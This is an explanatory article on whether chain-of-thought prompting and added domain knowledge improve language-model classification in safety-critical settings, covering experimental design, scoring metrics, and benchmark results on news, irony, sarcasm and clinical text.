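# Chain-of-thought prompting for classification in safety-critical domains

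## The three kinds of prompt and how a classifier is scored

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a large language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Classification means assigning an item to one of a fixed set of classes. Teams that wanted a text classifier used to train one on thousands of labelled examples. With a language model, they can skip this training and instead describe the classes in a prompt, paste in the item and read the label from the reply.

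A domain is safety-critical when a wrong label can lead to serious harm, such as a death or a crash. In these domains, missed hazards and false alarms also tend to differ greatly in how much harm they do. If a classifier misses a worn-out brake, an aircraft may run off a runway, whereas a false alarm about a sound brake delays a flight. Before anyone relies on a language model for such labels, they need to know whether expert knowledge in the prompt and written reasoning each improve the labels, and how much of any gain comes from each.

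### One task, three prompts

Suppose an airline wants to sort maintenance reports into "ground" and "release". This invented task and its rules are much simpler than real ones. One report reads: "Left main brake: wear pin flush with housing. No leaks. Reading light at seat 14C inoperative."

A direct prompt asks for the label only, with no written reasoning before it:

> Read the maintenance report below. Reply with one word, "ground" or "release".

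A generic reasoning prompt adds a request to reason and no subject knowledge:

> Read the maintenance report below. Think step by step. Then write "ground" or "release" on the last line.

A domain-informed prompt adds expert knowledge. It may or may not also ask for reasoning; this one does:

> You are a licensed aircraft engineer. "Ground" means the aircraft must not fly until someone repairs the defect. A brake wear pin flush with its housing means the brake has reached its wear limit. Ground the aircraft if any brake has reached its limit or any hydraulic line leaks. Do not ground it for cabin lighting defects alone. List each defect in the report below, compare it with these rules, then write "ground" or "release" on the last line.

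The reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final label. The brake report is easy to classify for a reader who knows what a flush wear pin means, and nearly impossible otherwise. A model without that fact could write a coherent trace that weighs "no leaks" against a broken reading light and concludes "release". If the prompt supplied the fact, the model might not need a trace.

### Where the reasoning prompts came from

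Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, where they tested it on arithmetic. They placed eight solved problems, with the working written out, before each new problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and gains on single-step problems were very small or negative.

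They concluded from these results, as a rule of thumb, that reasoning should help most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and the scaling curve is relatively flat, meaning that bigger models do little better than smaller ones under ordinary prompting. The brake report doesn't meet the first condition, because comparing it with one rule is enough to classify it. A label that depends on adding up several measurements comes closer to meeting it.

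Wei and colleagues also tried to rule out two other explanations for the benefit. If it came from extra computation, replacing the reasoning with a row of dots should also help, but scores stayed about the same as with no reasoning. If the worked solutions merely activated knowledge from training, reasoning placed after the answer should help as much as reasoning placed before it, but it also scored about the same as no reasoning. These results are decent evidence that the steps themselves improve performance in arithmetic, but much weaker evidence that they help when a label depends on a fact.

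Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the worked examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the added sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another arithmetic set, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy on MultiArith depended heavily on the wording. "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, and irrelevant sentences such as "It's a beautiful day" did no better than the direct prompt.

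Self-consistency came out of the same period. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled several reasoning traces for one question and took the majority answer. If the *m* samples end in answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

> the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, PaLM rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. The method suits classification, because it needs a fixed set of possible answers. It also muddies comparisons: an experiment that sets a 40-vote reasoning prompt against a single direct answer measures voting and reasoning together.

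### What "domain knowledge" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least five different additions to a prompt:

- an expert role, such as "You are a licensed aircraft engineer";
- class definitions, which state what each label means;
- decision rules, which connect an observation to a label;
- a reasoning procedure, which fixes the order of the steps;
- worked examples, which show earlier items with their labels and sometimes with reasoning.

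The role differs from the other two kinds of prompt because it contains no facts about the task. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that personas had no significant effect in most cases across six models, according to a table of earlier claims about prompting in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026). Definitions and rules can help far more, particularly when human annotators followed the same rulebook to produce the correct labels, because the model then receives the rules behind those labels. An airline would welcome that gain, but it isn't evidence about reasoning.

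A prompt that gives a procedure is harder to categorize. "List each defect, then compare it with the limits" tells the model what an engineer attends to and also makes it write a trace. Worked examples also convey several things at once, including the answer format. Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 examples from CommonsenseQA, with reasoning, before questions from AQUA-RAT, an algebra test. The examples contained no algebra, but both datasets are multiple choice, and accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%. Matching algebra examples raised it to 39.0%, so the unrelated examples produced more than half of that gain.

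### Why three prompts cannot separate knowledge from reasoning

Suppose the airline tests its three prompts, and the direct prompt scores 70, the generic reasoning prompt 68 and the domain-informed prompt 81. We can't conclude from these scores that reasoning works once an expert guides it. The domain-informed prompt adds knowledge to the generic prompt, and both knowledge and reasoning to the direct prompt. Because no prompt in the set has the knowledge without the reasoning, we can't tell whether the knowledge alone would have raised the score as much.

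The remedy is a two-by-two design, which crosses knowledge (absent or present) with reasoning (absent or present):

| | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 70 | 68 |
| Knowledge | ? | 81 |

If the missing cell is 80, the rules produced nearly all of the improvement and the trace added one point. If it is 69, the rules barely helped until the model reasoned with them. The three original scores are consistent with either result.

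The interaction puts a number on the difference between the stories:

> interaction = score with both − score with knowledge only − score with reasoning only + score with neither

The formula gives 81 − 80 − 68 + 70 = 3 points if the missing cell is 80, and 14 points if it is 69. It measures the gain from reasoning when the knowledge is present minus the gain when it is absent. A positive value means that knowledge and reasoning help each other. A negative value can mean that they substitute for each other, or that there was little room left to improve. For example, if knowledge alone reaches 97%, reasoning can add at most three points.

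The design only works if the cells in each row share the same knowledge text and the cells in each column share the same request to reason. The interaction combines four noisy scores, while an ordinary gain combines two. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so a test set big enough to detect a three-point gain can easily be too small to detect a three-point interaction.

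### From counts to scores

All the usual scores come from one table of counts. For example, an airline might have 1,000 maintenance reports, of which 20 truly call for grounding an aircraft. "Ground" is the positive class, the one the airline wants to catch.

| | Model answers "ground" | Model answers "release" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly "ground" | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Truly "release" | 49 | 931 | 980 |

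- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (15 + 931) / 1,000 = 94.6%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 15 / 64 = 23.4%.
- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags: 15 / 20 = 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier wrongly flags: 49 / 980 = 5%.

A classifier that always answers "release" is right on 980 of the 1,000 reports. Its accuracy is 98%, which is 3.4 points higher than the model's, but it clears all 20 dangerous aircraft to fly. When one class is rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a classifier does on the common class.

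Macro-F1 is a common fix. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted equally. Here the model's F1 is 0.36 for "ground" and 0.97 for "release", so its macro-F1 is 0.66. The always-release rule gets 0 and 0.99, for a macro-F1 of about 0.49. The model now ranks above the rule, as it should, but the score is noisy because 20 reports determine half of it. If the model caught one more dangerous aircraft, accuracy would rise by 0.1 points and macro-F1 by a full point.

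Macro-F1 also doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The model catches 15 aircraft that the always-release rule would miss, but raises 49 false alarms to do so. It is therefore worth using if a miss is more than 49 / 15, or about 3.3, times as bad as a false alarm. For aircraft brakes, a miss is surely far worse than that, but for other tasks it may be less serious, and then the same results would be a reason not to use the model.

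A change of prompt can also shift both kinds of error at once. A list of reasons to ground an aircraft may make the model answer "ground" more often for sound and unsafe aircraft alike, which raises both recall and the false positive rate. The classifier may be no better at telling the two apart and may only have moved to another operating point, the threshold that fixes both rates. Recall alone cannot distinguish a better classifier from a changed threshold, so evaluators of some high-volume filters compare recall at a fixed low false positive rate. A single one-word label offers no threshold to adjust. Self-consistency provides a rough one, since an operator could ground the aircraft whenever, say, at least three of ten sampled answers are "ground".

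All of this assumes that the scoring script reads the label correctly. In Kojima and colleagues' tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the direct prompt scored 12.7% with one phrase introducing the answer and 54.3% with the plainer "The answer is". The reasoning prompt scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases, so reasoning raised the score by 42 points or lowered it by 2, depending on the phrase. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% most likely reflects replies that the script could not read as yes or no.

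### Comparing two prompts on the same items

Suppose one prompt classifies 80% of 1,000 reports correctly and another classifies 82% correctly. How strongly this suggests that the second prompt is better depends on how often the two disagree, which the percentages don't show. A paired comparison runs both prompts on the same items and counts how many only the first gets right and how many only the second gets right. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which prompt is better.

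McNemar's test, which takes its name from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, works on those two counts. Let *b* be the number of items that only the first prompt gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and *b* and *c* would come out close together. The test statistic is

> χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With b = 10 and c = 30, the statistic is 400 / 40 = 10, and chance would produce a gap that large about twice in a thousand tries. With b = 90 and c = 110, the accuracies are the same 80% and 82%, but the statistic is 400 / 200 = 2, which is unremarkable. When b + c is small, below about 25, statisticians compute the coin-toss probability exactly.

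The test usually compares accuracy, so it counts a missed brake fault and a needless delay as equal errors. An evaluator who cares about recall can run it on only the truly positive items, but there are few of them. Suppose a new prompt raises recall from 15 to 18 of the 20 dangerous aircraft and still catches the original 15. The exact test gives p = 0.25, so on this test set an improvement that any airline would want can't be distinguished from chance.

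A significant result also applies only to the wording tested. A different phrasing of the same request might give a different result, as Kojima and colleagues showed when they tried 16 phrasings on MultiArith.

### What a direct prompt means for current models

In 2022 a direct prompt usually produced a direct answer, but many later models write out their reasoning even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that most models given no instruction produced brief reasoning before answering. Ariel and colleagues then tested 29 open-weight models that were told to give only the final answer. On GSM8K, 43% of the answers ran past 16 tokens (word pieces), and a judge model found at least one reasoning step in 63% of those long answers.

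They compared this "requested" direct answer with a "forced" one, in which the experimenter writes the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cuts it off after 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought raised the score of the most accurate model they tested, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the requested answer and 16.0 over the forced one. The gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which is closer to classification because its logic and language tasks mostly have short fixed answers. Only four of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined constrained the direct answer. Forcing the answer also has a flaw, because starting a reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer.

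This leak also affects the two-by-two design. When Ariel and colleagues added five examples that gave only answers, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when the model was free to write at length, and raised it by 2.9 points when it was not. An experimenter who adds examples as "knowledge" may therefore remove reasoning without noticing. Experimenters can guard against this by checking where in the reply the answer appears, as Sprague, Yin and colleagues did for all their prompts in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024).

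Built-in reasoning, which a model is trained to produce before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, makes the problem harder. Users can no longer switch it off on many leading models. OpenAI, for example, doesn't accept "none" as a reasoning setting for either GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 also reject requests to disable it, and Google's *Thinking* lists the same restriction for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Users also can't always force the answer by writing the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if they try.

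On a model with built-in reasoning, a direct prompt removes the visible reasoning but leaves the hidden reasoning. Testing the effect of adding "think step by step" then compares reasoning with slightly more reasoning, so one would expect small effects. Meincke and colleagues ran 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times each on three such models, and the phrase changed average accuracy by +2.9, +3.1 and −3.3 points. With Claude, at least, outsiders also cannot inspect the raw hidden reasoning, because Anthropic returns at most a summary.

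A prompt can sometimes make a reasoning model skip its thinking stage. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes one such prompt, with results that match or beat ordinary thinking as the number of samples grows. The paper counts a success when at least one of *k* samples is right. That measure is of little use for a two-class label, because five random guesses between two labels include the right answer 97% of the time.

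Experimenters can still run a condition without built-in reasoning on some current models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra has a "none" setting for reasoning, and OpenAI lists classification as a common use for it. Anthropic lets users turn thinking off on Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels. Ariel and colleagues also mention "decision models", which score a fixed set of options in a single pass and write no text.

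## Ordinary text classification: where step-by-step reasoning helps

Most people can label the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a film review without training, so tasks like these show what a request to reason does before expert knowledge enters. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested four small and five large language models on five of them:

- AG News: the topic of a news item (four classes);
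- TREC-QC: the type of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a place (six classes);
- SST-2: positive or negative sentiment in a sentence about a film;
- SemEval-2018 Task 3: whether a tweet is ironic;
- iSarcasmEval: whether a tweet is sarcastic.

Every prompt used the same template, which listed the labels without defining them and asked for exactly one. The direct prompt added nothing to this template, and the generic reasoning prompt added "Let's think step by step". A third strategy was self-consistency, and a fourth, "long" reasoning, raised the reply limit from 512 tokens to 2,048. The other three were tree of thoughts, which explores several branches of reasoning and keeps the best; graph of thoughts, which also lets branches merge; and bagging of cues, which pools the tentative labels from several independent fragments of reasoning. Guo and colleagues ran each combination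 five times between December 2025 and February 2026.

### Small gains on large models

Guo and colleagues put the gain from generic reasoning and self-consistency at typically 1 to 3 points on the large models. Averaging their macro-F1 scores over the five datasets gives a less generous picture:

| Model | Direct | Generic reasoning | Self-consistency | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
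| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 81.9 |

Generic reasoning adds an average of 0.5 points across the five models. DeepSeek-V3.2 accounts for all of that gain, as the other four lose an average of 0.3 points. Self-consistency adds 1.0 points and long reasoning adds 1.9.

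Differences this small are hard to trust. TREC-QC has 500 test questions, so a score near 88% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The five runs don't reduce that error much, because they reuse the same questions. A paired comparison would help, but the published scores don't include the counts required for one. Some of the compute-heavy strategies also show zero spread across runs for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Because random sampling was on, those scores more likely come from a single run than from five identical ones.

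The scores in two rows of the table may also not measure what the column headings suggest. Dividing Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by its published score per token gives about 370 tokens per TREC-QC question under the direct prompt, compared with about 58 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions average under eight words and the answer is one label, so Gemini was probably producing hidden reasoning even without the generic prompt's instruction to reason. Qwen3-Max used only about half as many tokens under "long" reasoning as under the generic prompt, so its lower score there is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

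The elaborate strategies did worst on the simple tasks. On AG News, tree of thoughts cut DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 81.5 to 65.4 and that of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 82.8 to 48.0. For a news item about an Indian state installing wireless kiosks, the direct prompt produced the correct label, "Sci/Tech", but tree of thoughts produced "World". A model that explores every detail of a short text will find several that suggest a wrong class. GPT-5.2 lost less than a point with this strategy, so stronger models seem better at ignoring these misleading details.

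### What the reasoning costs

For GPT-5.2, Guo and colleagues published the average number of tokens per run beside the average score, which makes the trade-off easy to see:

| Strategy | Tokens per run | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 82,000 | 87.3 |
| Generic reasoning | 170,000 | 87.1 |
| Long reasoning | 299,000 | 89.0 |
| Self-consistency | 1,058,000 | 87.7 |
| Tree of thoughts | 1,405,000 | 88.0 |
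| Graph of thoughts | 1,467,000 | 88.7 |

Long reasoning gained 1.7 points using less than four times as many tokens, while self-consistency gained 0.4 points using thirteen times as many. Across all nine models, generic reasoning on AG News used about 2 to 21 times as many tokens as the direct prompt. The 10- to 100-fold increases that Guo and colleagues highlight come mainly from strategies that generate many reasoning traces, such as self-consistency and tree of thoughts.

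The direct prompt gave the most macro-F1 per token for every large model on every dataset, but that ratio is a poor guide where errors are dangerous. An airline would pay for a few hundred extra tokens per report to catch one more worn brake. Token count matters more when a filter reads millions of items or when someone is waiting for the label.

### Irony, sarcasm and the bias towards one label

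The benchmark's largest effects are on irony detection, and they go in opposite directions. With generic reasoning, the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.19 to 61.97 macro-F1 on the SemEval-2018 tweets, while Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, rose from 44.02 to 66.07. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks, where a reader has to infer what the writer meant.

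The class counts suggest another explanation for much of Qwen3-8B's gain. In the *SemEval-2018 Task 3* test set (Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste, 2018), 60% of the 784 tweets are not ironic, so a program that always answered "not ironic" would be right 60% of the time. Qwen3-8B's accuracy with the direct prompt was 49%. Its two scores imply that it called about 700 of the tweets ironic, when only about 310 are.

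The sarcasm data are even more lopsided. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, asked writers to label their own texts as sarcastic or not, and the English test set has 200 sarcastic texts and 1,200 others. Always answering "not sarcastic" would score 85.7%. All nine models scored below that with the direct prompt, and Qwen3-8B scored just 32%. Of the 60 combinations of model and strategy tested without examples, only two scored above 85.7%, both with GPT-5.2.

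With two classes of known size, accuracy and macro-F1 are enough to estimate how many texts a model flagged. The estimates for iSarcasmEval, which assume that every reply contained a usable label, are:

| Model and prompt | Texts flagged (of 1,400) | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 1,150 | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, generic reasoning | 720 | 84% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 310 | 48% | 18% |
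| Llama-3.1-8B, generic reasoning | 800 | 96% | 50% |

Without reasoning, one model labeled nearly every text sarcastic and the other missed half of the sarcastic texts. With reasoning, both labeled a little over half of the texts sarcastic, and their macro-F1 scores were within a point of each other, at 53.0 and 52.2. Qwen's gain and Llama's loss therefore mostly reflect where each model started. It's unclear whether either model got better at telling sarcasm from sincerity. Each model's two results could lie on a single curve of recall against false alarms, in which case the prompt only changed how readily the model labels a text sarcastic.

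With step-by-step reasoning, Llama caught about 95 more sarcastic texts but raised about 394 more false alarms, and its macro-F1 fell by 10 points. The reasoning prompt would still be the better one in a safety-critical setting if a miss were more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

GPT-5.2's results are better evidence for the claim about subjective tasks. Generic reasoning barely changed its sarcasm score, but long reasoning raised macro-F1 from 75.0 to 79.4. By the same estimate, its false positive rate fell from about 19% to 15% with no loss of recall, which a threshold change alone can't explain.

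The results from the five large models give less support to the claim that reasoning helps more on subjective tasks. Generic reasoning added an average of 0.9 points on the two objective tasks, AG News and TREC-QC, but only 0.2 on the three subjective ones. On the irony tweets, it lowered the scores of three of the five models. The results for long reasoning fit the claim better, with average gains of 0.7 points on the objective tasks and 2.6 on the subjective ones, but nearly all of the subjective gain came from irony and sarcasm. Sentiment, which Guo and colleagues also count as subjective, rose by only 0.3 points, but the direct prompt already scored about 94 to 95, which left little room for improvement.

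Other results on social inference are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended thinking helped on questions about social intent, where the literal reading is misleading, but hurt on some questions about simple physics and the scope of words. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long deliberation was associated with failure on tasks about what other people believe or know. Capping the length of thinking reduced the errors, so the deliberation itself probably caused some of them, although hard questions may also lead to longer reasoning.

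The irony data may also give away some of the labels. Van Hee and colleagues found their ironic tweets by searching for hashtags such as "#not" and removed those tags before release. Yet one of Guo and colleagues' example tweets still ends with "#not" and another hashtag. If many test tweets kept their tags, a model could identify some ironic tweets by spotting the hashtag, which is much easier than inferring what someone meant.

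### Four examples can reverse the effect

If a direct prompt fails because the model has a poor idea of where one class ends and another begins, a few labelled examples might fix that without any reasoning. Guo and colleagues tried four examples with GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, with and without a request to reason. That makes a two-by-two design, with examples as the added knowledge. The macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B on three of the tasks were:

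| Task | Direct | Reasoning | Direct + examples | Reasoning + examples | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 78.3 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 85.0 | −6.7 |
| Irony (SemEval-2018) | 44.0 | 66.1 | 60.7 | 78.2 | −4.5 |
| TREC-QC | 81.8 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 85.9 | +13.5 |

On AG News, reasoning added 5.6 points without examples but subtracted 1.1 points with them. The examples apparently provided the same benefit with less computation. On irony detection, the examples replaced only part of the benefit, and reasoning still added 17.5 points. On TREC-QC, neither examples nor reasoning helped alone, but together they beat the direct prompt by 4.1 points.

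A question from TREC-QC suggests why. Asked to classify "Who was Abraham Lincoln?", a model answered "Human" directly and "Description" after reasoning. The dataset counts "Human" as correct, but "Description" is also sensible, because the question asks for an account of someone whose name we already know. Reasoning alone can't reveal which convention the annotators followed, but the model can reason from an example or a definition that shows it. The interaction was measured on only one small model with one set of four examples per task, so its size could easily change with a different choice. For GPT-5.2, the examples changed the gain from reasoning much less. The largest shift was on irony, where the gain rose from 0.1 points to 2.5.

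### The older evidence from mathematics and logic

Earlier work made these uneven classification results predictable. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers published at three conferences in 2024. Reasoning improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as an advantage for reasoning, because the reasoning prompts also used more computation. A fair test would let the direct prompt use as much computation, for instance by pooling the answers to several prompts.

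They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, up to 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. To find out why, they separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Most of the benefit came from carrying it out, but a conventional solver program did this better than the models when given a plan that a model had written.

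These models are old by now, but the mechanism still makes sense for classification. A written trace gives a model somewhere to store intermediate results. This is useful when the label depends on a sum, a count or a chain of conditions, but not when it depends on recognising a topic, which has no intermediate results to store.

### Splitting one choice into several

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) model mathematically when intermediate steps help. They treat any question with a fixed set of possible answers as a classification problem, and a chain of thought as a series of smaller ones.

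They begin with a classifier trained on *D* examples spread evenly over *m* classes. Its inputs vary along *d* independent directions. Adding classes hurts in two ways. Each class gets fewer examples, so a new input lies further from the nearest example of its own class, by a factor of m^(1/d). The classes also crowd together, so the classifier's output has to change more sharply between them, by another factor of m^(1/d). Multiplying the two gives

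> error ∝ m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d).

Now suppose the model reaches one of *N* answers through *n* smaller choices, with m₁, m₂, …, mₙ options. Any wrong step can spoil the answer, so the errors add up, while the numbers of options multiply to give *N*. For the same *D* and *d*, reasoning wins when

> m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d) < N^(2/d).

If d = 4, error grows with the square root of the number of options. Splitting a choice among 64 answers into three successive choices among four options reduces the relative error from √64 = 8 to √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. But splitting a choice among four answers into two successive choices between two options increases it from √4 = 2 to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.8.

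The formula also gives an ideal number of options per step, e^(d/2), or about 7 when d = 4. Splitting the problem into steps with fewer options than that raises the error again, which would explain why very long traces can hurt. When Nadgir and colleagues varied how long Qwen2.5-7B reasoned about mathematics problems, they found the lowest error at intermediate lengths, though they say this doesn't prove that language models have an optimal length.

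Most safety classifiers choose between a handful of labels, so the theory, taken literally, implies that they would gain little from reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* slightly supports this, since generic reasoning helped the large models more on the tasks with four and six classes than on those with two. But the tasks with four and six classes are also the objective ones, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of subjectivity. GPT-5.2's gain on sarcasm, a two-class task, is evidence against the literal reading. A yes/no label can cover many distinct situations, and a model may need to work out which one it faces before it can answer. The theory also assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible, and a model that has never learned what a flush wear pin means doesn't meet that condition.

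### Exceptions and patterns that are hard to put into words

Psychologists have known for decades that thinking aloud makes people worse at certain tasks. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this research to predict where reasoning would harm language models. They chose three tasks where they expected reasoning to hurt models as it hurts people, and three where they didn't.

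The task closest to real classification work involves a rule with exceptions. Each model saw a list of ten vehicles and had to assign each to one of two categories, learning from feedback after every guess. One feature matched the right category 80% of the time. Three others were irrelevant, and each vehicle had a unique colour, so the model could also memorise the answer for each colour. It went through the list until it got all ten right in one pass or had made 15 passes. All its earlier guesses and the feedback stayed in the prompt.

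Averaged over 240 lists, the passes needed were:

| Model | Direct | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o reached about eight correct out of ten after four or five passes and then stopped improving. The 80% rule yields the same score, so the model was most likely applying the rule to the exceptions too, even though the correct answers were already in the prompt. People who had to explain their answers made the same mistake in the original experiment. The set-up is artificial because it rewards pure memory, and few real classifiers see the same ten items repeatedly. But safety manuals contain many rules with exceptions, and a model that reasons its way to the general rule could easily miss the exceptions.

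Reasoning also hurt performance on a task where models judged whether a string of letters followed a hidden grammar, given 15 examples that did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with reasoning, and seven of the eight models tested with both prompts did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, rising from 65.9% to 67.7%. The pattern in such strings is statistical and hard to put into words, so a model that reasons step by step tends to replace it with a cruder rule.

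Reasoning gave better results when the answer depended on combining stated facts. Liu and colleagues gave models 80 statements about each of four apartments and asked which apartment was best overall. When the best one led by a wide margin, reasoning raised accuracy from 81% to 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 80% to 87% for GPT-4o. People do badly at this task because they can't hold so many details in mind, but the models had all the statements in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20%, largely because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning. Assigning a label by combining many stated risk factors looks more like the apartment task than the vehicle task.

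### Models with built-in reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer at once unless a prompt tells them to think. Meincke and colleagues tested three models with built-in reasoning and found that the phrase "Think step by step" changed average accuracy by only about 3 points, while making each request 20 to 80% slower (about 10 to 20 seconds). They used graduate-level science questions, where reasoning should help more than it does in sorting news stories, so the phrase probably helps even less in simple classification.

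Their results for older models show that reasoning can make answers less consistent, which average accuracy doesn't fully capture. They also counted how many questions a model got right in all 25 attempts. Reasoning raised the average accuracy of Gemini Flash 2.0 by 13.5 points and that of Claude Sonnet 3.5 by 11.7. On the stricter count, Sonnet still gained 10.1 points, but Gemini Pro 1.5 lost 17.2. Gemini Flash 2.5, which has built-in reasoning, lost 13.1 on that count, although its average fell by only 3.3. Reasoning made these last two models occasionally give wrong answers to questions they had otherwise answered reliably. An airline that runs each maintenance report through its classifier only once would have no way of noticing this.

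## Clinical records and medical questions: why generic reasoning often lowers accuracy

In the largest test so far, 82 of 95 models scored lower on clinical tasks with a generic reasoning prompt than with a direct prompt. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the test, which covered 87 tasks in nine languages. The result is surprising because working through hospital notes slowly ought to help a model read them. Doctors write these notes in a hurry, abbreviate, copy old diagnoses forward and leave the important numbers scattered over several pages.

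### Ninety-five models, 87 tasks

The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations. Both prompts described the task in detail. The direct prompt then required an answer in a fixed format and added "DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The reasoning prompt included instructions to work step by step and "PROVIDE DETAILED ANALYSIS BEFORE THE RESULT". Only the final answer counted towards the score.

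Chain-of-thought prompting also lowered the best models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 and GPT-4o by 3.5, from about 44 to 45 out of 100 with direct prompting. Of the 13 models that improved, none gained more than 2.2 points.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the models into five groups by direct score, and found that stronger models lost a smaller percentage of their score. Averaging the losses in points, from the same results, gives a different picture:

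| Group, by direct score | Average loss, % of score | Average loss, points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest fifth | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Second | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Third | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Weakest fifth | 9.9 | 1.9 |

The strongest models lost about as many points as the others. The percentage losses increase down the table mainly because weaker models start from lower scores, so they are poor evidence that the problem will disappear as models improve.

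The losses aren't specific to one wording. Wu and colleagues reworded both prompts in four ways and tested all five versions, including the original, on four models. All 20 combinations showed a loss, ranging from 1.2 to 3.4 points. Two of the rewordings told the model to reason like a clinician, but neither supplied medical knowledge or a diagnostic procedure.

The main weakness of these results as evidence about classification is that the score averages accuracy on classification tasks, F1 on tasks that extract facts from a note, and word overlap with a reference text on summaries and open questions. A model could therefore lose two points without getting any worse at assigning labels. Newer models have also replaced all the leading ones in the test.

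### Built-in reasoning helped on the same tasks

Eight of the Qwen3 models appear in the results twice, once with built-in reasoning on and once with it off. Their average scores form a two-by-two table:

| | Direct prompt | Generic reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning off | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| Built-in reasoning on | 36.1 | 34.0 |

With the direct prompt, built-in reasoning raised all eight models' scores by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Switching to the reasoning prompt removed about half of the average gain. So the harm comes from asking for a written analysis in the reply, while reasoning itself doesn't seem to harm these models on clinical text.

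The reply format may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A long analysis before a strictly formatted answer gives a model more chances to break the format and the scoring script more text to misread. In one analysis, Wu and colleagues kept only models that gave a valid response more than 90% of the time under the reasoning prompt, which implies that some models fell short. Built-in reasoning happens before the reply starts, so it carries less of this risk. It also comes from training that rewarded correct answers, whereas a model without that training may only produce text that resembles an analysis.

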